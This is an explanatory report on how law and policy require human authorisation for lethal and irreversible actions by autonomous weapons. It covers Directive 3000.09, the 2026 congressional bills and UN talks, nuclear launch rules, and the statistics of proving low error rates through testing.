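# Human authorisation for lethal and irreversible actions by autonomous systems, and how unauthorised actions are classified as incidents

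## What does it mean for a human to authorise an action?

A human authorisation requirement is a rule that a machine may not take certain actions until a person has approved them. Governments debate such rules for weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves. Software companies face a similar choice with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or moving money. In both fields, the requirement mostly concerns actions that kill people or that nobody can undo. The main alternative is to let the machine act without approval, as long as its mistakes are rare enough.

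The question of what counts as human authorisation is older than modern AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, has been in service since 1980. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes that it can search for a threat, track it, fire and check the result with no input from its operator. Guns like this have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians, but Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places. The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which first appeared in 2012. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days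 to update the directive, so its 2023 definitions may change.

### Lethal and irreversible actions

A lethal action is one intended to kill, or foreseeably likely to kill. A strike on a bridge full of traffic is lethal even if the attacker only wants to destroy the bridge. Shooting down an unmanned drone over open sea is a use of force but not a lethal one. A May 2025 draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person. The definition was gone by September because, Sari reports, the chair considered it unnecessary. Directive 3000.09 applies to both lethal and non-lethal force.

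An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo in the time available. Killing always qualifies. For most other actions, it depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup holds a copy and irreversible if no backup exists. Some cases fall in between, such as when a backup takes two days to restore but a hospital needs the patient's record within the hour. A fixed list of dangerous commands therefore won't identify the irreversible ones. Somebody has to know the state of the backups at that moment, which is a large part of the difficulty with software agents.

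### Three arrangements and one drone

Per-action authorisation means that a person with the necessary authority must approve each action before it happens. Standing authorisation means that a person approves a class of actions once, within stated limits of target, place and time. Human supervision means that a person watches the system act by itself and can stop it.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars in a valley between 2 and 4 p.m. She has a drone that can circle, recognise radar emissions and dive on their source.

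With per-action authorisation, the drone detects a radar at 14:20 and sends its position and a camera image to an officer. He can see that the radar stands at the edge of a village with nobody in view, and can compare the image with his intelligence reports. He approves an immediate strike on this radar. When the drone finds another at 14:50, he has to decide again. If jamming cuts the link, the drone does not strike, which is one reason armed forces are interested in weapons that do not need one.

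With standing authorisation, the officer decides before launch that until four o'clock the drone may strike any radar in the valley that matches a list of enemy signatures. He knows what the reports say about the valley and how the drone performed in tests, but not which radars it will find, when it will find them, or whether a farmer will have parked beside one. He decides that every strike the drone could make within those limits is acceptable. The Israeli Harpy works roughly like this. Sari describes how, after launch into a set area, it compares emissions with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation.

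That gap in the officer's knowledge is the main concern of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that commanders who cannot know the particular target must judge the lawfulness of all possible strikes in advance, allowing for any foreseeable change between launch and impact. This seems manageable for a two-hour operation in an empty valley but probably isn't for a week-long one in a city, so the ICRC wants limits on the duration, scale and area of such operations.

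With human supervision, the officer gives the same approval before launch and then watches the feed. At 14:20 the drone locks on to the radar and begins its dive, and he has perhaps fifteen seconds to abort. He may know as much about this radar as he would under per-action authorisation, but he is deciding whether to interfere rather than whether to approve the strike. If he is looking at another screen, the strike goes ahead, whereas under per-action authorisation it would not. The phrase "human oversight" covers both arrangements, which obscures their opposite defaults. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

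The common labels draw on the same distinctions but fit them loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with weapons that engage only targets a person has selected, "on the loop" with weapons a person can monitor and halt, and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. Standing authorisation has no label. An officer who approved strikes on a class of targets in one valley during a two-hour window made a real decision, but he is "out of the loop" once the drone is flying unwatched. The label "in the loop" also doesn't specify what the person is there to decide. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force" as a safety principle, Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* pointed out that, without the full contract with the Pentagon, it was hard to say what people would be in the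 loop for.

One approval may also cover several targets, because an engagement is one use of force against one target or one specified group of targets. The Pentagon's examples of such a group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a group. Approval to strike the six tanks now crossing a certain bridge is therefore per-action authorisation, while approval to strike any tank of that model is standing authorisation. The number of tanks struck or people killed does not affect the classification.

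### What makes an authorisation valid

A person pressing a button is not enough. Five conditions seem necessary, and several of them have counterparts in military practice.

1. The right person gives the approval. In NATO's targeting procedure, the alliance's council settles which sets of targets planners may develop at all, and some sensitive targets need higher-level approval before planning proceeds. A drone operator's consent cannot replace that approval.
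2. The person has adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the machine. Directive 3000.09 requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the status of the system, so that they can make informed decisions.
3. The person has time to refuse, and some practical way of refusing. Sari observes that automation can narrow an operator's decision to one of confirmation.
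4. The approval has a defined scope. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and failing that it must break off or obtain further input from the operator.
5. The approval comes before the act. A commander who endorses a strike afterwards may accept responsibility for it, but she has not authorised it.

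An action is unauthorised if no valid approval existed at the time, or if it exceeded the approval given. This can be hard to judge, particularly for standing authorisation, because an approval can stop being valid as time passes. Sari cites work from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that leaves open how long an assessment made before launch remains valid once the weapon is active.

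The person's state of mind also matters. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) criticises "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in the diplomatic debate, as too vague, and proposes "mindful" control instead, meaning control based on deliberate, conscious judgment. The proposal identifies a real gap, because an approval could satisfy all five conditions on paper and still be a reflex, and a log of button presses would not show whether the person had deliberated.

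### Who decided, and whether it was right

An authorisation rule concerns who decides, so it is separate from an error rate, which measures how often the outcome is wrong regardless of who or what decided. For weapons, a wrong outcome would include hitting an unlawful target or causing more harm to bystanders than the law permits.

Whether an action was authorised is a separate question from whether it turned out well. If the officer in the valley approves a strike on a vehicle he takes for a radar truck, and it turns out to be a television van, the strike was authorised but mistaken. Now suppose a clock fault keeps the drone circling past four o'clock, and at 16:10 it destroys a genuine enemy radar with nobody else nearby. The target was lawful and the result was what the commander wanted, but no approval covered a strike at that time. An error statistic would count the van strike as a failure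 and the late radar strike as a success, while a log of unauthorised actions would include only the radar strike.

Let $N$ be the number of actions, $U$ the number taken without valid approval and $E$ the number that turned out wrong. An authorisation rule requires $U = 0$, while an accuracy standard requires $E/N \le \varepsilon$ for some tolerable rate $\varepsilon$. Neither condition implies the other. If a force approves all 1,000 of its strikes and gets 50 wrong, $U = 0$ but the error rate is 5%. If a force's drones make 1,000 strikes, 200 of them outside the approved area, and get 10 wrong, the error rate is 1% but $U = 200$.

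The target for unauthorised actions is zero because every one counts as a breach, even though some will occur when equipment fails or people exceed their authority. Consent to surgery works the same way. A hospital that operated on two in every thousand patients without asking them could not defend itself by citing its excellent survival rate, because it had a duty to ask each of them.

A commander can also easily meet the target dishonestly by approving strikes on "anything hostile, anywhere, until further notice". Almost nothing the drone does can then be unauthorised, so $U$ falls to zero even though no person has judged any particular strike. A count of unauthorised actions therefore means little unless the reader also knows how broad the approvals were.

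Directive 3000.09 contains an error-rate test, which requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary explains this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This requirement expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a system could reach by never firing. The Pentagon defines an unintended engagement as force used on people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to strike, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The definition depends on intention rather than approval, and the radar destroyed at 16:10 was arguably an intended target all along.

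### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A human therefore chooses the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon can operate under standing authorisation, with or without a supervisor. Under the Pentagon's directive, both kinds should allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as human approval of each strike.

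The definitions class a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what its users intend it to do. The Pentagon counts homing missiles that look for their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen target. Sari points out that the same sort of missile starts to become autonomous, even with unchanged hardware, if the crew widens the search area so that the seeker may select any target of a given class.

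There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the American one is broader than many people expect. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* contrasts it with a 2011 British definition, which required a capability to understand "higher level intent and direction". A ship's gun meets the American definition but clearly fails the British one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that prevailing definitions generally include mundane equipment that has existed for decades. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz complained that when the AI company Anthropic spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", nobody knew what the phrase meant.

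Much of the dispute is about whether the person or the machine "selects" the target when a person chooses the category "enemy missiles" and the machine finds a particular missile. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets within parameters its controller sets, and does not select them by its own reasoning. The ICRC counts both close-in defensive guns like the Phalanx and mines as autonomous weapons, because they apply force in response to their surroundings with no further human intervention. The Pentagon excludes mines from the directive, and Sari says that a mine typically reacts without choosing between possible targets.

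A newer disagreement is over whether software can count as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition excludes decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that a program which picks targets and directs drones to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update.

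The gap that worries Bondar and Mande would arise if, for example, a program selected a target and a drone engaged it simply by flying to the coordinates it received. Someone who looked at each separately might conclude that neither is an autonomous weapon. The drone is not semi-autonomous either, because no operator chose the target, and a program cannot be an operator under the revised directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. The UN group's draft of June 2026 addresses the gap by describing an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components", so one part of the system can select the target and another can strike it.

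## Which military rules require a human decision for each use of force?

Hardly any military rules outside those for nuclear launch require a human decision for each use of force. American rules for conventional weapons require human judgment at some point before a weapon fires, and an order given hours earlier can be enough. Several bills in Congress would require more, but none of those with published details would require authorisation for each action. At the UN, the Red Cross wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, which would still allow strikes that nobody approved individually.

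### What Directive 3000.09 asks of a commander

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this omission was deliberate. He says the drafters used the phrase to mean an informed human decision before force is used, which a commander can make for a whole mission. The 2012 version didn't mention a human in the loop either, as CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

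In one of Horowitz's examples, a sailor normally controls the Phalanx gun directly but can switch it to an automatic mode if more missiles arrive than a person can track. Horowitz counts two human judgments, the commander's decision to protect the ship with this weapon and the sailor's decision to switch modes. Neither decision concerns a particular missile. Another example is a future air-to-air missile for places where radio links don't work. It would use image recognition to look for a target after launch, and nobody could call it back. The human judgment would lie in the commander's order to use force and the operator's decision to launch. Horowitz also imagines an uncrewed aircraft with orders to shoot down enemy bombers, where the commander who sent it would be accountable for every missile it fired.

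All of these are standing authorisations. Horowitz is more doubtful about an autonomous tank, which would meet a much greater variety of circumstances and targets. He expects it to need extensive human oversight and a narrower mission. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to accept on a "cleaner" battlefield, such as an air battle between military aircraft.

The phrase seems to rule out little. Horowitz himself says that a human always authorises lethality and sends the forces. If that authorisation is enough, a commander can hardly breach the requirement, however many targets the weapon then selects. The requirement's strictness depends on the word "appropriate", which has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). One official could take it to require closer control of a tank in a city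 than of a missile over the ocean, while another could accept a mission order as enough for both.

The case for such a loose standard is mostly practical. Horowitz expects American forces in the Pacific to fight without reliable communications, and a weapon that needs human approval for each target is useless when communications fail. He also argues that nobody supervises a conventional guided missile all the way to its target. That is true, but it is a stronger argument against requiring continuous control than against requiring a human to choose the targets, because the crew usually know what they fired the missile at, even if they may be unable to recall it.

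### Reviews and exemptions

The directive's procedural requirements are firmer. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the checks that every weapon goes through. Horowitz describes the reviewers' list as simple and based on existing rules. The weapon must work as intended, and its developers must show that forces could use it lawfully. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Research, prototypes and early experiments need no senior review, because the first review comes only when a weapon is about to enter the acquisition system.

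Weapons that defend bases and ships against attack, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from the extra reviews if an operator supervises them. Non-lethal systems are exempt too, and CSIS gave cyber weapons as another example under the 2012 version. Horowitz justifies the exemptions by arguing that the ordinary reviews already cover these weapons well enough, and that there are decades of experience with ship defence.

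In a senior review, officials judge whether the drone performs well enough to be fielded and whether its controls allow suitable judgment. Their approval does not authorise any use of force. They may give it years before the drone flies over the valley, and they know nothing about the radars there. The commander still has to supply the judgment, and the directive lets her decide how much of it to exercise in advance.

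The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objected that the United States had no government-wide policy and that the directive did not cover the CIA, the police or border control. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about these weapons.

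Yet the directive may have held autonomous weapons back more than its wording required. According to Lawfare, some leaders inside the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier, and Horowitz says that many people there believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. It is much less clear how often a review stopped or changed a weapon. DefenseScoop noted in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the department has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

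### "A human is always in the loop"

Pentagon officials describe a stricter standard than their own policy sets. In June 2026 one official told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. Another official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department maintains in Directive 3000.09 itself that a human operator has always been in the loop.

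The second claim is wrong if it means that the directive contains such a requirement, because the man whose office rewrote it says the omission was intentional. The first could still be true of current practice, since armed forces can be more careful than their rules require, but that depends on which decisions count as "critical". If the critical decision is to launch the drone, a human was in the loop even though the drone chose which radars to attack by itself. The statement about AI technologies is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the department doesn't regard the gun's software as AI.

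Horowitz blames some of this on people confusing two loops. A commander is always in the operational loop, deciding to send forces and approving their mission, while the tactical loop concerns the individual shot. He would drop the word "loop" and talk about human responsibility instead. That would stop officials from promising a control that policy doesn't require, though responsibility is an easier standard to meet, because a commander can be responsible for a strike she didn't know about until it was over.

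The same Bloomberg report described a change in targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved the revised version in April 2026 without disclosing it. The revision is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition. A new chapter on the future of targeting says that current systems have a human in the loop who initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

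The first of those changes would replace human authorisation of each action with human supervision, and the second would remove the supervising officer as well. Directive 3000.09 already permits both.

The chapter describes a possible future and does not approve any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the effects and timing of attacks in their area. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but according to Bloomberg it doesn't supply them. The doctrine is therefore good evidence that military planners expect human approval of each strike to become less common, but weak evidence that anyone has already abandoned such approval.

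### The order for a new directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December, no new version had been made public, nor had any report that the Pentagon had missed the deadline.

The Pentagon may have issued a new directive without publishing it, or the update may be late. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, and the April doctrine is a recent revision that it did not publish. The 2023 text is still the latest version available to the public.

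The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version would contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which amounts to human supervision. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

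It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". If officials regard the senior reviews as such a barrier, an updated directive could keep the wording on appropriate human judgment but weaken the review procedure behind it. Tan and others have concentrated on how the revision should define autonomy, but changing the reviews could matter just as much, because for many weapons they are the only point at which someone outside the program must ask how much control a commander will have.

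### What Congress might add

Some of the wording in the 2026 bills repeats the Pentagon's directive. Much of the bills' importance is that the Pentagon could not rewrite them if they became law, whereas it can change the directive at any time.

The main proposed legislation is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, Congress's annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would also have to let operators supervise them, intervene and return to manual control, and they would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would write the existing review process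 into law, but it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Most of this language comes from a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The draft also takes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senator Elissa Slotkin offered a separate proposal. The Arms Control Association considers the Coons-Reed text's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

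Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's circumstances, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. An operator who could have stopped a strike but never looked at the screen would seem to satisfy this definition.

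The bill also heavily qualifies its duties. Weapons must allow supervision and intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The second qualification is close to circular, because a manufacturer who builds a drone without a radio link could argue that supervision in flight is not appropriate given the design, even though a rule on supervision ought to address the lack of a link.

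The bill does set one strict condition. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the department's office for realistic weapons tests, must certify that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility. The certification requires an adversarial test under conditions such as jamming, and new tests after any significant software update. The rule regulates how unsupervised weapons enter service, which presupposes that they are lawful. The committee's draft gives the director's office a large role in testing, although the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

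The bill also requires regular checks that operators can still identify targets and assess threats manually if the autonomous system fails. A closing clause allows weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. Ship-defence guns, which are already exempt from the directive's senior reviews, would therefore remain lawful.

#### Schiff's HALO Act

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. For each "engagement or class of engagements", the Secretary of Defense would have to identify a designated commander who is accountable under military and international law. That commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". This goes further than Kelly's bill, which requires a weapon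 that makes human judgment possible but doesn't require a particular person to exercise it.

The bill's words "or class of engagements" nevertheless allow standing authorisation. One commander could be accountable for every strike on enemy radars in a valley during one afternoon. This reading is more likely because the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. A general responsible for hundreds of drones has no time to look at each radar. Placing accountability at this level makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible, but less likely that this person saw the target.

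Its limits on scope are stricter. A weapon could not enlarge its own set of targets, area or time without explicit human authorisation, and the designated commander would have to review any use of force against targets that nobody had previously authorised. The same clause also requires the commander's review before the weapon takes "actions contravening applicable law", which oddly seems to imply that a review could make such actions acceptable.

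Schiff's proposal departs most from current policy on lost communications. If the link to an uncrewed platform degraded or failed, the weapon would be barred from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2012 version of the directive placed a similar limit on semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms, and Schiff would extend it to autonomous weapons.

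Suppose that jamming cuts the drone off at 14:35, and it finds its second radar at 14:50. No operator selected that radar, so on the plainest reading the drone is not allowed to attack it. But the clause covers individual targets, specific groups, and "general classes or specific types of targets" that the operator had not selected. A military lawyer could argue that this wording allows an operator to select a whole class in advance, as the officer did before launch when he approved any radar on the list of enemy signatures. If that argument succeeded, jamming would do little to limit which radars the drone could attack. A court or the Pentagon would have to choose between the two readings, unless Congress added a sentence to settle the question.

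The table applies the texts to the drone and, for comparison, includes a rule that does require a human decision for each use of force. The entries are interpretations, since none of the texts discusses such a case.

| Rule | Second radar, link working, nobody watching | Second radar, link jammed | Radar outside the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allowed | Allowed, if the weapon passed review for such use | Break off or ask the operator |
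| Senate committee draft | Allowed, though operators must be able to supervise | Probably allowed | As under the directive |
| HALO Act | Allowed, if the commander's approval covers such radars | Barred on the plainest reading | The designated commander must review it first |
| Per-action authorisation | An officer must approve it | Not allowed | An officer must approve it |

Schiff's rule on lost communications does not appear among the requirements that the Arms Control Association lists for the committee's draft.

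#### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its own version of the authorisation act, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate has not passed a version. The committee had approved its bill, S. 4784, by 18 votes to 9, but a procedural vote to start debate fell short at 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate did not return to the bill. Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise instead.

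A Senate plan for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems and a restriction on share buybacks and dividends at defence contractors are two of the remaining differences between the chambers, according to a Greenberg Traurig briefing. The briefing does not mention the provisions on human judgment, so it doesn't show whether House negotiators accept them. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still described support for an autonomous warfare command in the bill as doubtful, which suggests the compromise was unfinished.

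None of these provisions is currently binding, and both bills lapse if Congress does not enact a final text by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the language he wrote with Coons could return next year even if it fails to pass this year. It might also be stronger, since he would no longer need a Republican majority to accept it into the draft.

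### The talks at the UN

The international debate has taken place since 2014, mostly in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. States asked the group to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group agreed on a set of elements on 4 September 2026, and the treaty's Review Conference issued a two-year mandate that November. The elements do not bind any state by themselves, and because the convention works by consensus, a single government can stop them from becoming law.

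The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he considers "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Since 2021 the Red Cross has asked states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

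The Red Cross position forbids more than the American directive, but it does not require a human to authorise each action. The drone in the valley, which attacks radars rather than people, could comply if its mission were short, its area were small and free of civilians, and its operator could call it off. For attacks on people, the position comes close to requiring a human decision each time, because a human has to select the target if no machine may do so.

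Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, guaranteed by a treaty. The United States has consistently opposed the phrase. Horowitz explains that it implies an unrealistic level of supervision, which many existing guided weapons fail to meet, let alone unguided ones. This objection is strongest if "control" means being able to intervene until impact. A campaigner could reply with an easier test, that a person decided where the weapon should land, which an unguided shell passes and a self-targeting drone fails. The two sides disagree partly about which meaning of "control" they are discussing.

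The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, above all the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Horowitz presents as a companion to the directive. Russia says existing humanitarian law is sufficient and has resisted a new treaty. In 2023, 152 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while Russia voted against it and China abstained.

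China says it favours a ban, but its 2022 working paper to the expert group proposed a narrow one, covering only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Their characteristics include a complete absence of human intervention, no way of ending the attack, indiscriminate effects and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all of these to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it. China could then sign the treaty and still build the drone in the valley, along with most other weapons that anyone is likely to want.

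Since 2022, Britain has asked for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American phrase. According to one line in *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, an article on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, the Financial Times had learned that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. This is poor evidence that Britain may relax its policy, because the line is second-hand and gives no detail about the weapons or the rule. If accurate, it would still be hard to interpret, because Britain has denied that even the Phalanx selects its own targets.

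### Nuclear launch

The clearest example of an absolute rule is the one for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz quotes this commitment as the exception to his claims about the loop. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment contains the word "appropriate" or allows for an acceptable rate of machine launches.

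Requiring a human decision is a much smaller military disadvantage for nuclear launches than on a battlefield. On a battlefield, a drone that needs human approval can't strike a radar if its link is jammed, which may lose the battle, and a force that wants to strike thousands of targets a day may not have enough officers to look at each one. States rarely, if ever, decide to launch nuclear weapons, and they already reserve that decision for one person or a few. A single mistaken launch could also kill millions. The only real pressure against requiring a human decision is speed, since an incoming attack may leave a president a few minutes to decide.

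The legal basis is weaker than the wording suggests. A posture review is a statement of policy that the next administration can replace, and the statement with China is a political commitment. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision, but the provision contains no prohibition or penalty. Guidance that accompanied the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from these decisions, but NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". That prohibition therefore appears to be gone, unless an unpublished document has restored it.

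The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban has no exception for practicability or system design, and if enacted, it would be the only provision in the bill that requires a human decision every time. Democratic and Republican members of Congress first sought such a ban in 2023.

Even so, the ban is narrower than the 2022 promise, because it covers the decision to launch but not the actions that inform it. It also does not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill on 2 June. A warning system could mistake a flock of birds or a sensor fault for an attack, and software could draw up the list of cities or bases to strike in reply. If a president with four minutes to decide then ordered the launch, it would be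 a catastrophic mistake even though a human had authorised it.

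## Can testing show that the error rate is low enough?

Any rule that lets a weapon act on approval given in advance depends on the weapon rarely going wrong. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, designers must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels. The obvious way to show this is to test the weapon many times and count its failures. Testing can establish a failure rate below 1 in 100 fairly easily, and below 1 in 10,000 with a lot of work. But testing usually can't establish a rate below 1 in a million, which is roughly what a force planning tens of thousands of strikes needs to have a good chance of making no mistakes.

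### The rule of three

Suppose the radar-hunting drone has some unknown probability $p$ of hitting the wrong target each time it strikes. If the trials are independent and $p$ stays the same, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen $n$ clean trials wants to know which values of $p$ are still believable. By convention, she rules out any value that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left, known as the 95% upper bound, satisfies

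$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who runs 300 trials without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. She needs about 30,000 such trials to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to claim a rate below 1 in a million.

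These numbers are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong during the test. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000 trials, rather than 30,000, to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would still go wrong at least once in 30,000 trials about 78% of the time.

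*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

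One way around this is to measure something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), of the safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out in a mailing-list reply to the study that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Seat belts and air bags prevent deaths in many crashes, and would still do so in driverless cars, so the crash rate is a reasonable guide to the death rate. This works less well for weapons. Testers could count the drone's misidentifications instead of the deaths it causes, but the two rates will be nearly the same unless something stops the drone after a misidentification.

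### What a proven rate permits

Suppose the tests do establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and a force then makes 50,000 engagements over the course of a war. If the true rate is as high as the tests allow, the expected number of wrong engagements is five. The probability of at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-5} \approx 99.3\%.$$

A commander who relies on such a rate should therefore expect some wrong strikes. Whether law and morality allow her to accept them is a separate question. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, with testing times that assume 100 live trials a day.

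| Failure rate | Clean trials needed | Testing time | Expected wrong in 50,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 500 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 82 years | 0.05 | 5% |

If "low enough" means a 95% chance of getting through the war without a wrong strike, the force needs about 58 error-free trials for every engagement it plans, or about 2.9 million trials for 50,000 engagements.

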